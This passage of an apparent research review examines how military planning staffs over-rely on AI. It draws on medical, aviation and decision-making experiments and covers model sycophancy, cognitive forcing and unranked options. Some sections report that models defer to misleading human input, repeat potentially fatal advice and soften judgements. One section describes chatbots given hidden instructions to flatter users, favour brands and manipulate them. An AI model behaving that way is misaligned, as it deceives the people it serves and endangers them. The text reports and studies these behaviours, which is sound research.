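Copying of this kind makes the model's agreement much weaker evidence that the staff is right. As an invented example, suppose the staff thinks there is a 50% chance that the northern site is the better one. A model that has not seen the draft might choose the north 80% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. If that model agrees with the draft's choice of the north, the chance that the north is better rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Now suppose that seeing the draft raises those rates to 95% and 90%. Agreement then raises the chance only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, although the officers would read much the same reassuring paragraph in both cases.

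A participant who broke the rules by pasting in only the case would have received a more independent second opinion than one who followed them.

### How far newer models defer

Some models newer than GPT-4 resist the user's view much better. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed each case first on its own and then together with a doctor's reasoning, again with instructions to do its own analysis.

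Good reasoning from the doctor helped every model configuration. On average, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because the model could copy it from the doctor's list. When the doctor's reasoning was misleading and left out the correct diagnosis, the model found it 5.4 points less often on average than when working alone. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting lost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first, but only 1.7 to 4.4 on its higher reasoning settings.

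The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11%. A staff with a current model should therefore expect less copying than Everett and colleagues found, but should not assume there will be none, because misleading input made the diagnosis significantly worse in 14 of the 21 configurations.

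Arguing with the model is not a good way to find out whether the draft is right, because whether it concedes may depend more on the model than on the argument. When Lopez and colleagues challenged models' diagnoses, GPT-4o accepted every correct argument when its diagnosis was wrong, but it also accepted plausible but incorrect arguments 97% of the time when its diagnosis was right. GPT-5's reasoning versions changed their diagnoses much less often, accepting about 27% of the correct arguments and 6–7% of the incorrect ones.

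Explaining a wrong answer did not always make it more persuasive, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the doctor explained the incorrect one, but 74% when the doctor asserted it without explanation. If planning works the same way, a note that the colonel wants to cross in the north could sway a model more than a page of argument for the northern site.

Models have deferred like this for some time. In *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?*, Sayin, Minervini and colleagues tested a small version of Llama 2 on yes-or-no medical questions. It answered about 80% correctly on its own, but at most 5% when the prompt included a physician's wrong answer with an explanation. Outside medicine, *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models sometimes reversed their position on a claim when given arguments against it.

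*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgements of personal posts with their replies to users. The replies were more agreeable or less committed, and often softened or left out a negative judgement. An officer who asks "what do you think of our plan?" may therefore get a gentler review than the model would give the same plan in a neutral evaluation.

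### The bare problem first

For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the clinician gets the AI's independent diagnosis before entering any human reasoning. That protects the model from the doctor's view, but if the doctor reads the result straight away, it exposes the doctor to the model's view. A staff can avoid both problems because a model can write a plan that nobody reads until later:

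1. An officer outside the planning team gives the model the higher headquarters' order, the terrain and intelligence data, and the list of units and equipment. The officer saves the resulting plan without showing it to the planners.
2. The staff writes its own draft.
3. The staff opens the saved plan and lists the decisions on which the two differ.
4. In a new conversation, the model gets the staff's draft and critiques it.

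In the river example, the saved plan might call for a feint in the north and a night crossing by the brigade in the south. The list of differences would then include the site, the hour and the feint. The staff has to explain why it rejected the south, and the answer may be that nobody checked whether the farm track can carry tanks. An engineer can check, and if the track will hold, the commander gets a second COA that is distinguishable from the first. If the saved plan also crosses in the north, that supports the draft, but not strongly, because the model was probably trained on much of the same doctrine the officers learned.

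The hard part is deciding what counts as the bare problem. A medical vignette is ready-made, but a staff writes much of its own problem description during mission analysis. If that description already calls the northern road "the main axis", the model will receive the staff's conclusion along with the facts. The officer should pass on facts and leave out judgements. The input must state that there is only one set of bridging, or the model may well propose a double crossing again, but it must leave out the staff's preferred site. Saved chat histories and shared folders need the same care, because a tool that can search the staff's files may find the draft even if the officer leaves it out of the input.

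The model should still see the draft eventually, because expert reasoning improved all 21 configurations in the Lopez study and officers know things that are not in the order. A separate conversation for the critique seems sensible because models tend to be overconfident in their first choices and underconfident when criticised (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, 2025). A model that has just written the southern plan may stick to it too firmly or drop it too readily.

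How the staff words its request also matters. Lopez and colleagues found that, in three models they tested, stating at the start that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning restored the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. A staff could do the same by marking its doubtful assumptions, such as how long the smoke will last. It could also present the draft as a plan for review without saying who wrote it, although none of these studies tested that on military plans.

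Another safeguard is to run the model several times and keep only the recommendations that recur. When Lopez and colleagues kept only those that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated fell from 32% to 5%. The filter kept 73% of the helpful ones. For a military staff, however, it could discard a useful idea, such as a feint that appears in only two of the 20 runs. It makes more sense to read the rare suggestions and reject the bad ones than to filter them all out.

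A synthesis is convenient, but the staff should not rely on it alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the tool failed to display the synthesis in 10% of AI-second cases. Where the model had already copied the doctor's diagnoses, the synthesis would have shown false agreement. If the two plans are written separately, an officer can check each line of the synthesis against them. For a brigade plan with perhaps eight major decisions, the officer could also write the comparison by hand.

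No trial has tested this exact sequence with doctors or military staffs. Running the model again takes minutes, but reading a second plan and settling the differences will take a staff much longer than the 92 seconds it took the doctors. The brigade has 16 hours to produce its order, so it may have to limit the comparison to the decisions that would be hardest to reverse once the first battalion is in the water.

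## Delays, advice on demand and forced questions

Cognitive forcing slows people down before they accept the AI's advice, for example by making them wait for it or answer a question about it. In the best-known experiment, these steps helped people resist some of the AI's mistakes, but on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did worse than people who had no AI. Later experiments with other tasks and steps have mostly been disappointing. One likely reason is that a pause only helps if a second look can reveal the mistake.

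### From diagnosis to AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses are due to bias or to putting the facts together badly rather than to a lack of knowledge. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, wrote about cognitive forcing strategies for such errors in 2003. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, drew on that work to apply forcing to AI advice. They distinguish it from education, which teaches doctors about common biases to improve their later decisions. Forcing acts during the decision, when the doctor has to go through a checklist, take a time-out before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Studies cited in the paper indicate that forcing improves diagnosis more than education does. The trial in Pakistan fits that view, since 20 hours of AI training did not stop physicians from doing worse when the AI's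 advice contained errors.

Cognitive forcing is based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). System 1 uses shortcuts that usually work well. System 2 takes effort, so people use it sparingly. A planner reading a paragraph on bridging in the model's draft uses System 1 to assume that the numbers add up, but needs System 2 to check them against the equipment list.

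The theory would explain why adding explanations to AI advice often fails to prevent overreliance. An explanation helps only if people work through it, which takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Telling people to be careful may not help much either. Automatic processes can influence behaviour before deliberation starts and are relatively resistant to voluntary correction, according to *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of research on bias. A forcing step has the advantage that it does not rely on people deciding to think harder.

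People seem to treat current AI tools the same way. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Wharton School paper in which people tended to adopt AI answers without critical thought. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

Dual-process theory is only a rough guide. Much of an expert's skill is fast pattern recognition, and an engineer may sense that a crossing timetable is wrong before working out why. Slow thinking also cannot supply facts that a person lacks. Experiments record people's answers rather than their reasoning, so when a forcing step reduces overreliance, people may have examined the advice more carefully or may have trusted the AI less.

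### A simulated AI that misread photographs of meals

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on 199 American adults from Mechanical Turk. For each question, participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient on 75% of the questions. On the others it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which had few anyway. For a plate of rice and broccoli, for example, it would miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

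Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestions immediately, with an explanation of how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three further designs added a forcing step:

- Answer first: participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: the message "AI is processing the image" stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. The researchers expected people to form a guess in the meantime and then check the AI's explanation against it.
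- On request: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The idea was that people pay more attention to an explanation they have asked for.

Each participant worked under two conditions, with 12 scored questions in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Right ingredient identified | 49% | 8% | 27% |
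| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient and replacement both right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Right ingredient identified | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient and replacement both right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct ingredient choices when the AI was wrong, but people still accepted its wrong choice almost half the time. They would have done far better on those questions without AI. Overreliance clearly fell only for identifying the ingredient. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, it went from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

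Overall performance did not change. Going by the averages, people with a forcing step did about five points worse at identifying the ingredient when the AI was right, which cancelled most of their gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show whether waiting works better than answering first or asking for advice. The mistakes were also easy to see, since anyone who looked at the photograph again could find the rice. Some mistakes in a plan, such as a wrong number of bridging sets, are as easy to check, but a staff has to look through many pages to find them, and nobody tells it that a quarter of the pages are wrong.

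### Liking a design and doing well with it

Participants also rated each design on five-point scales. They found the forcing designs somewhat more complex than seeing the AI's advice immediately (2.95 against 2.64), but did not find the task harder. With forcing, they trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though neither difference was statistically significant. They liked working without AI least.

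These drawbacks are small, but Buçinca and colleagues also report that participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task difficult were better at spotting the right ingredient on those questions. The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it protects people from the AI's mistakes.

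The correlation could also run the other way, because someone who notices the AI overlooking the rice has good reason to trust it less. It is therefore weak evidence that a forcing step has to be unpleasant to work. But it suggests that a staff should not choose between procedures by asking which one officers like best, since the officers happiest with the tool may be the ones who miss its mistakes.

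Professionals might tolerate more friction than online volunteers. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes an expert who expects people in medicine and law to be more willing to accept it, while users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand effort. The experiment did not test this prediction, because it did not include professionals.

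### Who benefits from being made to think

Need for cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into a high and a low group. The high group did better at the task overall, identifying 67% of the right ingredients compared with 44% in the low group. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the high group also gained more from cognitive forcing.

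The detailed results are less clear about whether the groups differed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, nearly the same gain. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group. Only the high group's drop was statistically significant, but that does not show that the groups differed. The best evidence for a difference is the complete decision, where the high group rose from 2% to 11% and the low group only from 3% to 6%.

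Other studies differ on how much this trait matters. In an experiment on loan approvals, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in need for cognition. The experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) found that people high in need for cognition benefited more from the AI's explanations. Some researchers want to adapt the AI's support to each user, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* identifies need for cognition as a particularly relevant difference between users. The evidence is too limited to justify assigning staff work based on personality tests.

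In the meal experiment, people high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than seeing the advice at once, while ratings from people low in need for cognition hardly differed between the two. If the same holds for officers, complaints about a forcing step may come mainly from officers who benefit from it at least as much as their colleagues do.

### Questions about an AI's plan

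Unlike these three designs, the experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked people about the AI's reasoning. It is the closest experiment to staff work because participants had to review plans. The plans were for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. Each plan listed the steps the AI would take and came with the resulting draft. The researchers used GPT-4o to prepare both the plans and the drafts.

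The 214 online participants each reviewed five plans, three of which contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was for use. One group then had to pick a step and identify what the AI must have assumed in proposing it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

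Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the "what if" group. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who answered no question. The abstract says the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the result could mean that asking about assumptions reduces overreliance, that asking "what if" increases it, or a little of both.

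An appendix adds to the confusion. It reports a regression that adjusts for the task and for participants' personality and experience with AI, and there the order of the groups is exactly reversed:

| Group | Rank by raw accuracy | Adjusted "accuracy" in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% |
| Both questions | 2 | 42% |
| No question | 3 | 52% |
| What if | 4 | 58% |

The results for the tasks are reversed too. In the raw data, people were less accurate on plans with planted errors, but in the regression they were more accurate on them. The simplest explanation is that the regression counted mistakes instead of correct answers, which would make the figures in the right-hand column error rates.

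If so, participants given the assumptions question had less than half the odds of making a mistake compared with those given no question (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). However, the appendix also gives a p-value of 0.33 for the same two groups after a correction for multiple comparisons. With six pairs of groups, such a correction might raise 0.002 to about 0.01, but not to 0.33. Until someone reanalyses the data, asking about assumptions is promising but unproven.

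Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the question might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. When prompted about assumptions, this person went back to one step and noticed that the AI had relied on information that was not in the source material. The double crossing has the same kind of flaw, because it assumes a second set of bridging. A staff officer who had to write down what the plan assumes about bridges would probably find it. In the experiment, though, GPT-4o had written multiple-choice answers for each step, and a staff would need to write its own.

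The poor results for the "what if" question are not a reason to skip the wargame, which involves a similar question. Participants briefly imagined one step failing, whereas a wargame tests the whole plan.

Here too, people's opinions did not match the results. Online participants rated the combination of the two questions as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group.

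### Forcing that failed in mental-health emergencies

Vejandla and colleagues (2025, *Scientific Reports*) tested three forcing designs on 373 people who made decisions about mental-health emergencies with a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, none of the designs reduced the influence of the AI's bias, and this was particularly true for people low in need for cognition.

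In an earlier experiment, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between calling for medical help and calling the police. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, but when a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. The bias had no such effect when the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation. Changing the form of the advice therefore worked in a setting much like the one where cognitive forcing later failed.

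One possible reason for the failure is that the bias is visible only across many cases, while sending the police may look defensible in each one. In the meal experiment, by contrast, the evidence against the AI was in the photograph. Planning models could have similar biases. If a model tended to favour attacks along main roads, each of its plans might look reasonable, and pausing before reading one would not reveal the tendency. A staff would have to compare many of the model's plans to find it.

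### A warning with and without a forced reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested cognitive forcing against a different problem, chatbots that manipulate their users. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that followed hidden instructions. At ten points the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, pretended to have human memories, raised an unrequested topic or gave harmful advice. The researchers measured how often people went along with the manipulation.

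A separate AI monitored some participants' conversations. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and showed a warning with a question to reflect on. One group could dismiss the warning, while another had to type a reply before continuing. Two more groups got no warnings but read a briefing on manipulation before the chat, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

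| Group (30 people each) | Went along with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning with forced reply | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning differed significantly from no intervention. In one choice, half of the people who got no intervention picked a hotel that was both more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got the plain warning. The forced reply added no measurable benefit, but it may not have been worse than the plain warning either. With 30 people in each group, the nine-point gap between them could be chance.

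The monitor's error rates imply that people in that group had to reply to alerts about 13 times in 28 turns, including about four times where the script had no manipulation. They could type anything, even a single word, to continue. People who face that many alerts may start treating them as a formality. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give to language models, also mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and the "alert fatigue" that physicians develop.

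This experiment measured resistance to manipulation, not the ability to find honest mistakes, so it provides little evidence of how often a staff would catch a bad plan. But it suggests that a timely warning can help even when people don't have to respond to it. The traffic-light ratings that improved physicians' diagnoses worked in a similar way. Warnings require something that can detect the problem, however, and a miscount of bridges is much easier to detect than a set of COAs that all share one idea.

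### Showing only part of the explanation

Another form of forcing gives people only part of the AI's reasoning, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network of points and 210 people who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

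Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits poorly with the theory behind cognitive forcing, because people who had to do less of the reasoning themselves caught more mistakes.

The type of task probably matters. A route is easy to check if each leg and its length are shown. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five other experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Language models often give explanations that are fluent but hard to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was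 inconsistent.

It makes more sense for a staff to ask the model for reasoning that officers can check than to hide half of it. A table listing each unit, its route, its start time and the bridging it needs is easier to verify than a paragraph on why a dawn crossing preserves momentum, and the table would show two sets of bridging in use at the same hour.

### Forcing steps for a staff

A 30-second wait would be pointless in planning. It may be long enough to form a guess about a plate of food, but forming an independent view of a river crossing takes hours. A delay of hours amounts to withholding the model for a while, which did not protect the War College team.

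Advice on request is unlikely to add much either, because ordinary chatbots already work that way. The physicians in Pakistan had AI advice on request, and its errors still lowered their scores. Of the three designs in the meal experiment, only answering first would change how most staffs work.

A question about assumptions looks like the best addition, although the evidence for it is weaker than the headline suggests. It suits the MDMP because staffs already write down their planning assumptions during mission analysis. Before any part of the model's plan goes into a COA, each specialist could write down what that part assumes about their field and check it against a source other than the model. The engineer would check how many bridging sets are available, and the intelligence officer would check what the enemy can see from the hills. A reply such as "Assumes two sets of bridging; we have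 one" is more useful than "reviewed", which might be all that a compulsory text box produces.

Such questions should be few. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing for the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. For the brigade, those cases would include the choice of crossing site and the use of its only bridging equipment. A dozen officers working in parallel for ten minutes on one question would use two hours of staff time but only ten minutes of the 16 hours available. No experiment has tested this approach with a military staff.

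## Unranked options in place of a recommendation

A staff can also ask the model for several courses of action instead of one plan, or for the evidence for and against each, and tell it not to recommend one. Officers then have no single proposal to anchor on. In one experiment, people who got evidence instead of a recommendation copied fewer of the AI's mistakes, but their decisions were only slightly better. A list of options can also limit a staff's thinking almost as much as one plan does.

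### What a set of options still gives away

When the brigade's lead planner asked for a plan, the model returned a double crossing, and anyone who disliked it had to argue the staff out of it. Suppose the planner instead asks for four unranked COAs. The model might return a double crossing at dawn, the same crossing at dusk, a northern crossing behind smoke and a southern crossing by night. No plan is the default now, so the officers need a reason to choose any of them, but the workflow is still AI-first.

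Even in an unranked set, one plan has to come first, and readers may well take it for the best. An officer can shuffle the plans before anyone reads them, ideally into a different order for each reader. Readers may still favour the first plan they see, but the whole staff is less likely to favour the same one.

Uneven detail has a similar effect. If the northern crossing gets a page with timings and the southern one gets four lines, the northern one looks better thought out. A fixed form helps by giving every COA the same length and the same headings, such as site, hour, order of units, bridging needed and main risk. Staff can easily spot an empty bridging heading, but they might not notice the same omission in free prose.

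Weak options are harder to deal with, because they can make a mediocre plan look like the obvious choice. Staffs produce them even without AI. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, describes staffs that habitually write the one COA they were directed to write, "with two throwaways". A model can add throwaways in seconds. Brender, a retired Army major who has taught the MDMP, gets plans that really differ by listing the main risks first and then finding more than one way to counter each. If enemy troops are watching from the hills, for example, the brigade could blind them with smoke, cross at night or draw their attention with a feint. Asking a model for one COA built on each of these methods will probably produce more variety than just asking for three COAs.

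Neither shuffling nor a fixed form helps with assumptions that all the options share. The four plans come from the same model and the same description of the problem. If the model has the speed of the current wrong, all four plans will probably repeat the error, and planners can mistake the repetition for confirmation.

### Thirty pilots and a route between two storms

An early experiment shows that people can adopt a single suggestion even when they look at alternatives. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, four flights with bad weather ahead. All could sketch new routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel and time. Ten had only this tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence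 and rain. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

The program wrongly treated weather forecasts as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. That route was chosen by one of the ten pilots who had only the sketching tool, three of the ten who could ask for suggestions, and four of the ten who got one automatically. Layton and colleagues report no significance test, and with groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

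Another flight gave a clearer result. In both groups with access to suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed close to a storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose it, and six stayed further from the storm. Both routes were reasonable, but the sketchers' comments showed that they had considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. They had to choose each leg themselves, so they had looked closely at where the route passed the storm.

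The pilots who accepted the bad eastern route had done some planning of their own. Nine of the ten who got automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction on that flight. Several considered going west, rejected that because of moderate turbulence near the end, and fell back on the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. The suggestion had become the default, which an unranked set of options does not provide.

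Some pilots who worked without suggestions also chose inefficient routes. On a third flight, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots took the northern route. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went east around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed.

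Layton and colleagues therefore suggested that the computer should show the best route of each kind, for example one north of the storm and one south of it. They expected that having to choose would make pilots look at the weather. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a suggested route was poor. They did not test the idea. For the brigade, the same approach would mean asking for the best northern crossing, the best southern crossing and the best plan with a feint.

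### A ranked list of five diagnoses

The best-known recent test of showing people a list from a language model seems at first to count against offering options. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed their own answers. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

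| | No AI | Single diagnosis | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first diagnosis correct | – | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | – | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| AI's wrong first diagnosis followed* | – | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Radiologists' accuracy on comparable cases† | 78% | 90% | 96% | 94% |

\* The ranges depend on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong.
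† These are cases in which the AI was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats.

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain over working without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Radiologists given the list did about as well as with no AI, and they accepted the AI's wrong first choice more than twice as often as the other groups did.

But the list group also received worse advice. The first diagnosis on the list was right in 13 of the 20 cases, compared with 16 for the diagnosis reached by step-by-step reasoning. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other traits, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the list shrank from 9.7 points to 3.9 and was no longer significant. A different adjustment, for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. On comparable cases,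 radiologists did about equally well with either format, but their scores were so high that the AI must have been right on most of those cases. These results are therefore little help in judging how people handle the AI's mistakes.

The experiment only partly tests unranked options, because its list was a recommendation with four lower-ranked alternatives. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the first diagnosis is labeled "Best Fit" and the last "Least Likely". Removing the labels and shuffling the list might well have made the top-ranked diagnosis less persuasive.

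It would not have helped with what the list left out. The patient in that example had melanoma of the eye, which was not among the five diagnoses, though the step-by-step version named it. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research on fault trees, diagrams of the ways something can go wrong, which suggests that a list makes people less likely to think of what is missing. A longer list may have a stronger effect because it looks more complete. The model's four crossing plans have the same weakness, since none includes a feint. A staff could leave a fifth form blank and require officers to fill it with a plan unlike the other four before they choose.

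### Evidence without a recommendation

Some researchers propose that the AI supply only evidence. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this approach "evaluative AI" and explains it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

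An evaluative tool may narrow the options to a few likely ones, but the user decides which to examine. A planner might ask for evidence for and against the southern crossing. The model would list the cover from the woods as an advantage and the poor farm track as a drawback, and the planner could then ask the same about the northern crossing. Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions, where an accountable person has time to explore. A brigade plan fits that description better than most of the tasks on which researchers have tested the approach.

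Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best results came from those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that a neutral list is not enough for a staff, and that officers should settle on a tentative choice and ask the model for the strongest evidence against it.

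Tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. The most favourable test is in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), where 302 lay people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, but no prediction. The AI was wrong on half of the houses. When it was wrong, the prediction group chose the same price level as the AI 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the evidence group. When it was right, the prediction group chose a different level 18% of the time, compared with 24% for the evidence group. The evidence group's judgements were slightly better overall and took no longer.

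That balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. Withholding the prediction prevented about 21 wrong agreements per 100 wrong predictions and about 7 right ones per 100 correct predictions. Even if every wrong agreement it prevented had become a right answer, withholding would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The task had three price levels, so some of those people will have picked the other wrong level, which makes the true threshold higher. A staff with a good model could lose more than it gains by withholding predictions, unless the model's rare mistakes are severe enough to lose a battalion.

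Evidence can also mislead without a recommendation. Le and colleagues report that the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and that every participant chose medium. A false statement that the northern road is "outside enemy observation" will mislead planners whether or not the model recommends going north.

A later experiment found no benefit from evaluative AI. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The score was the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. People who saw only the AI's estimate scored 0.173, people without AI scored 0.200, and people who could click buttons to see the evidence for and against scored 0.230. The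 differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The evidence group took 52 seconds per person, and the group that saw only the estimate took 41.

Only 63% of the evidence group opened the evidence every time. The group also seems to have done less thinking of its own. When asked how they had decided, people without AI named an average of three facts about the strangers, such as age or education, while the evidence group named 1.6. In the house-price experiment, the evidence was on the screen from the start, which may partly explain its better result. A staff that tries this approach should print the evidence on each COA's form so that officers don't have to ask for it.

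The most recent test looked for an effect that average accuracy can hide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their measure of how much evidence people needed before they answered yes was

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that people reported, F is the share of absent themes that they reported by mistake, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who reports 50% of real themes and 10% of absent ones has a c of 0.64. At 60% and 15% the person is about equally good at telling the two apart, but c falls to 0.39, because the person now says yes on weaker evidence.

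Accuracy was about the same in all groups. A recommendation lowered c, the threshold for saying yes, by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference to c, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. People who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. People without AI seem to have said yes too rarely, so a lower threshold was not necessarily bad here. It would matter more to an intelligence officer who has to judge whether the far bank is clear of the enemy.

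One group in this experiment got a recommendation along with tools for exploring other interpretations, and its threshold fell by 0.21, about as much as with the recommendation alone. If plans work the same way, listing three alternatives below the plan the model recommends will do little to counter the recommendation's influence, and the staff would have to hide the recommendation instead.

### What an unranked list throws away

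Hiding the ranking also removes information about which option is most likely to be right. In the radiology experiment, the first of the five diagnoses was right in 65% of cases, and one of the other four was right in another 15%. A doctor who picked at random from a shuffled list of the five would be right only 16% of the time. Radiologists do not pick at random, but without the ranking they have to rely on their own knowledge to judge which diagnosis is most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the same point about sets of possible answers, which do not indicate how credible each answer is.

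The length of the list can restore part of that information. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, makes each list just long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, so a long list suggests the model is uncertain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a randomised trial with three classification tasks, in which people were more accurate with these lists than with lists of a fixed length. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) applies a related idea to chains of decisions, where an AI limits the available actions and a person picks one.

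Nobody can calibrate a set of plans in this way, because there is no record of right answers. The staff can still avoid asking for a fixed number of COAs. If only two ways of crossing the river are workable, a request for four will produce two throwaways.

### The staff still has to recommend

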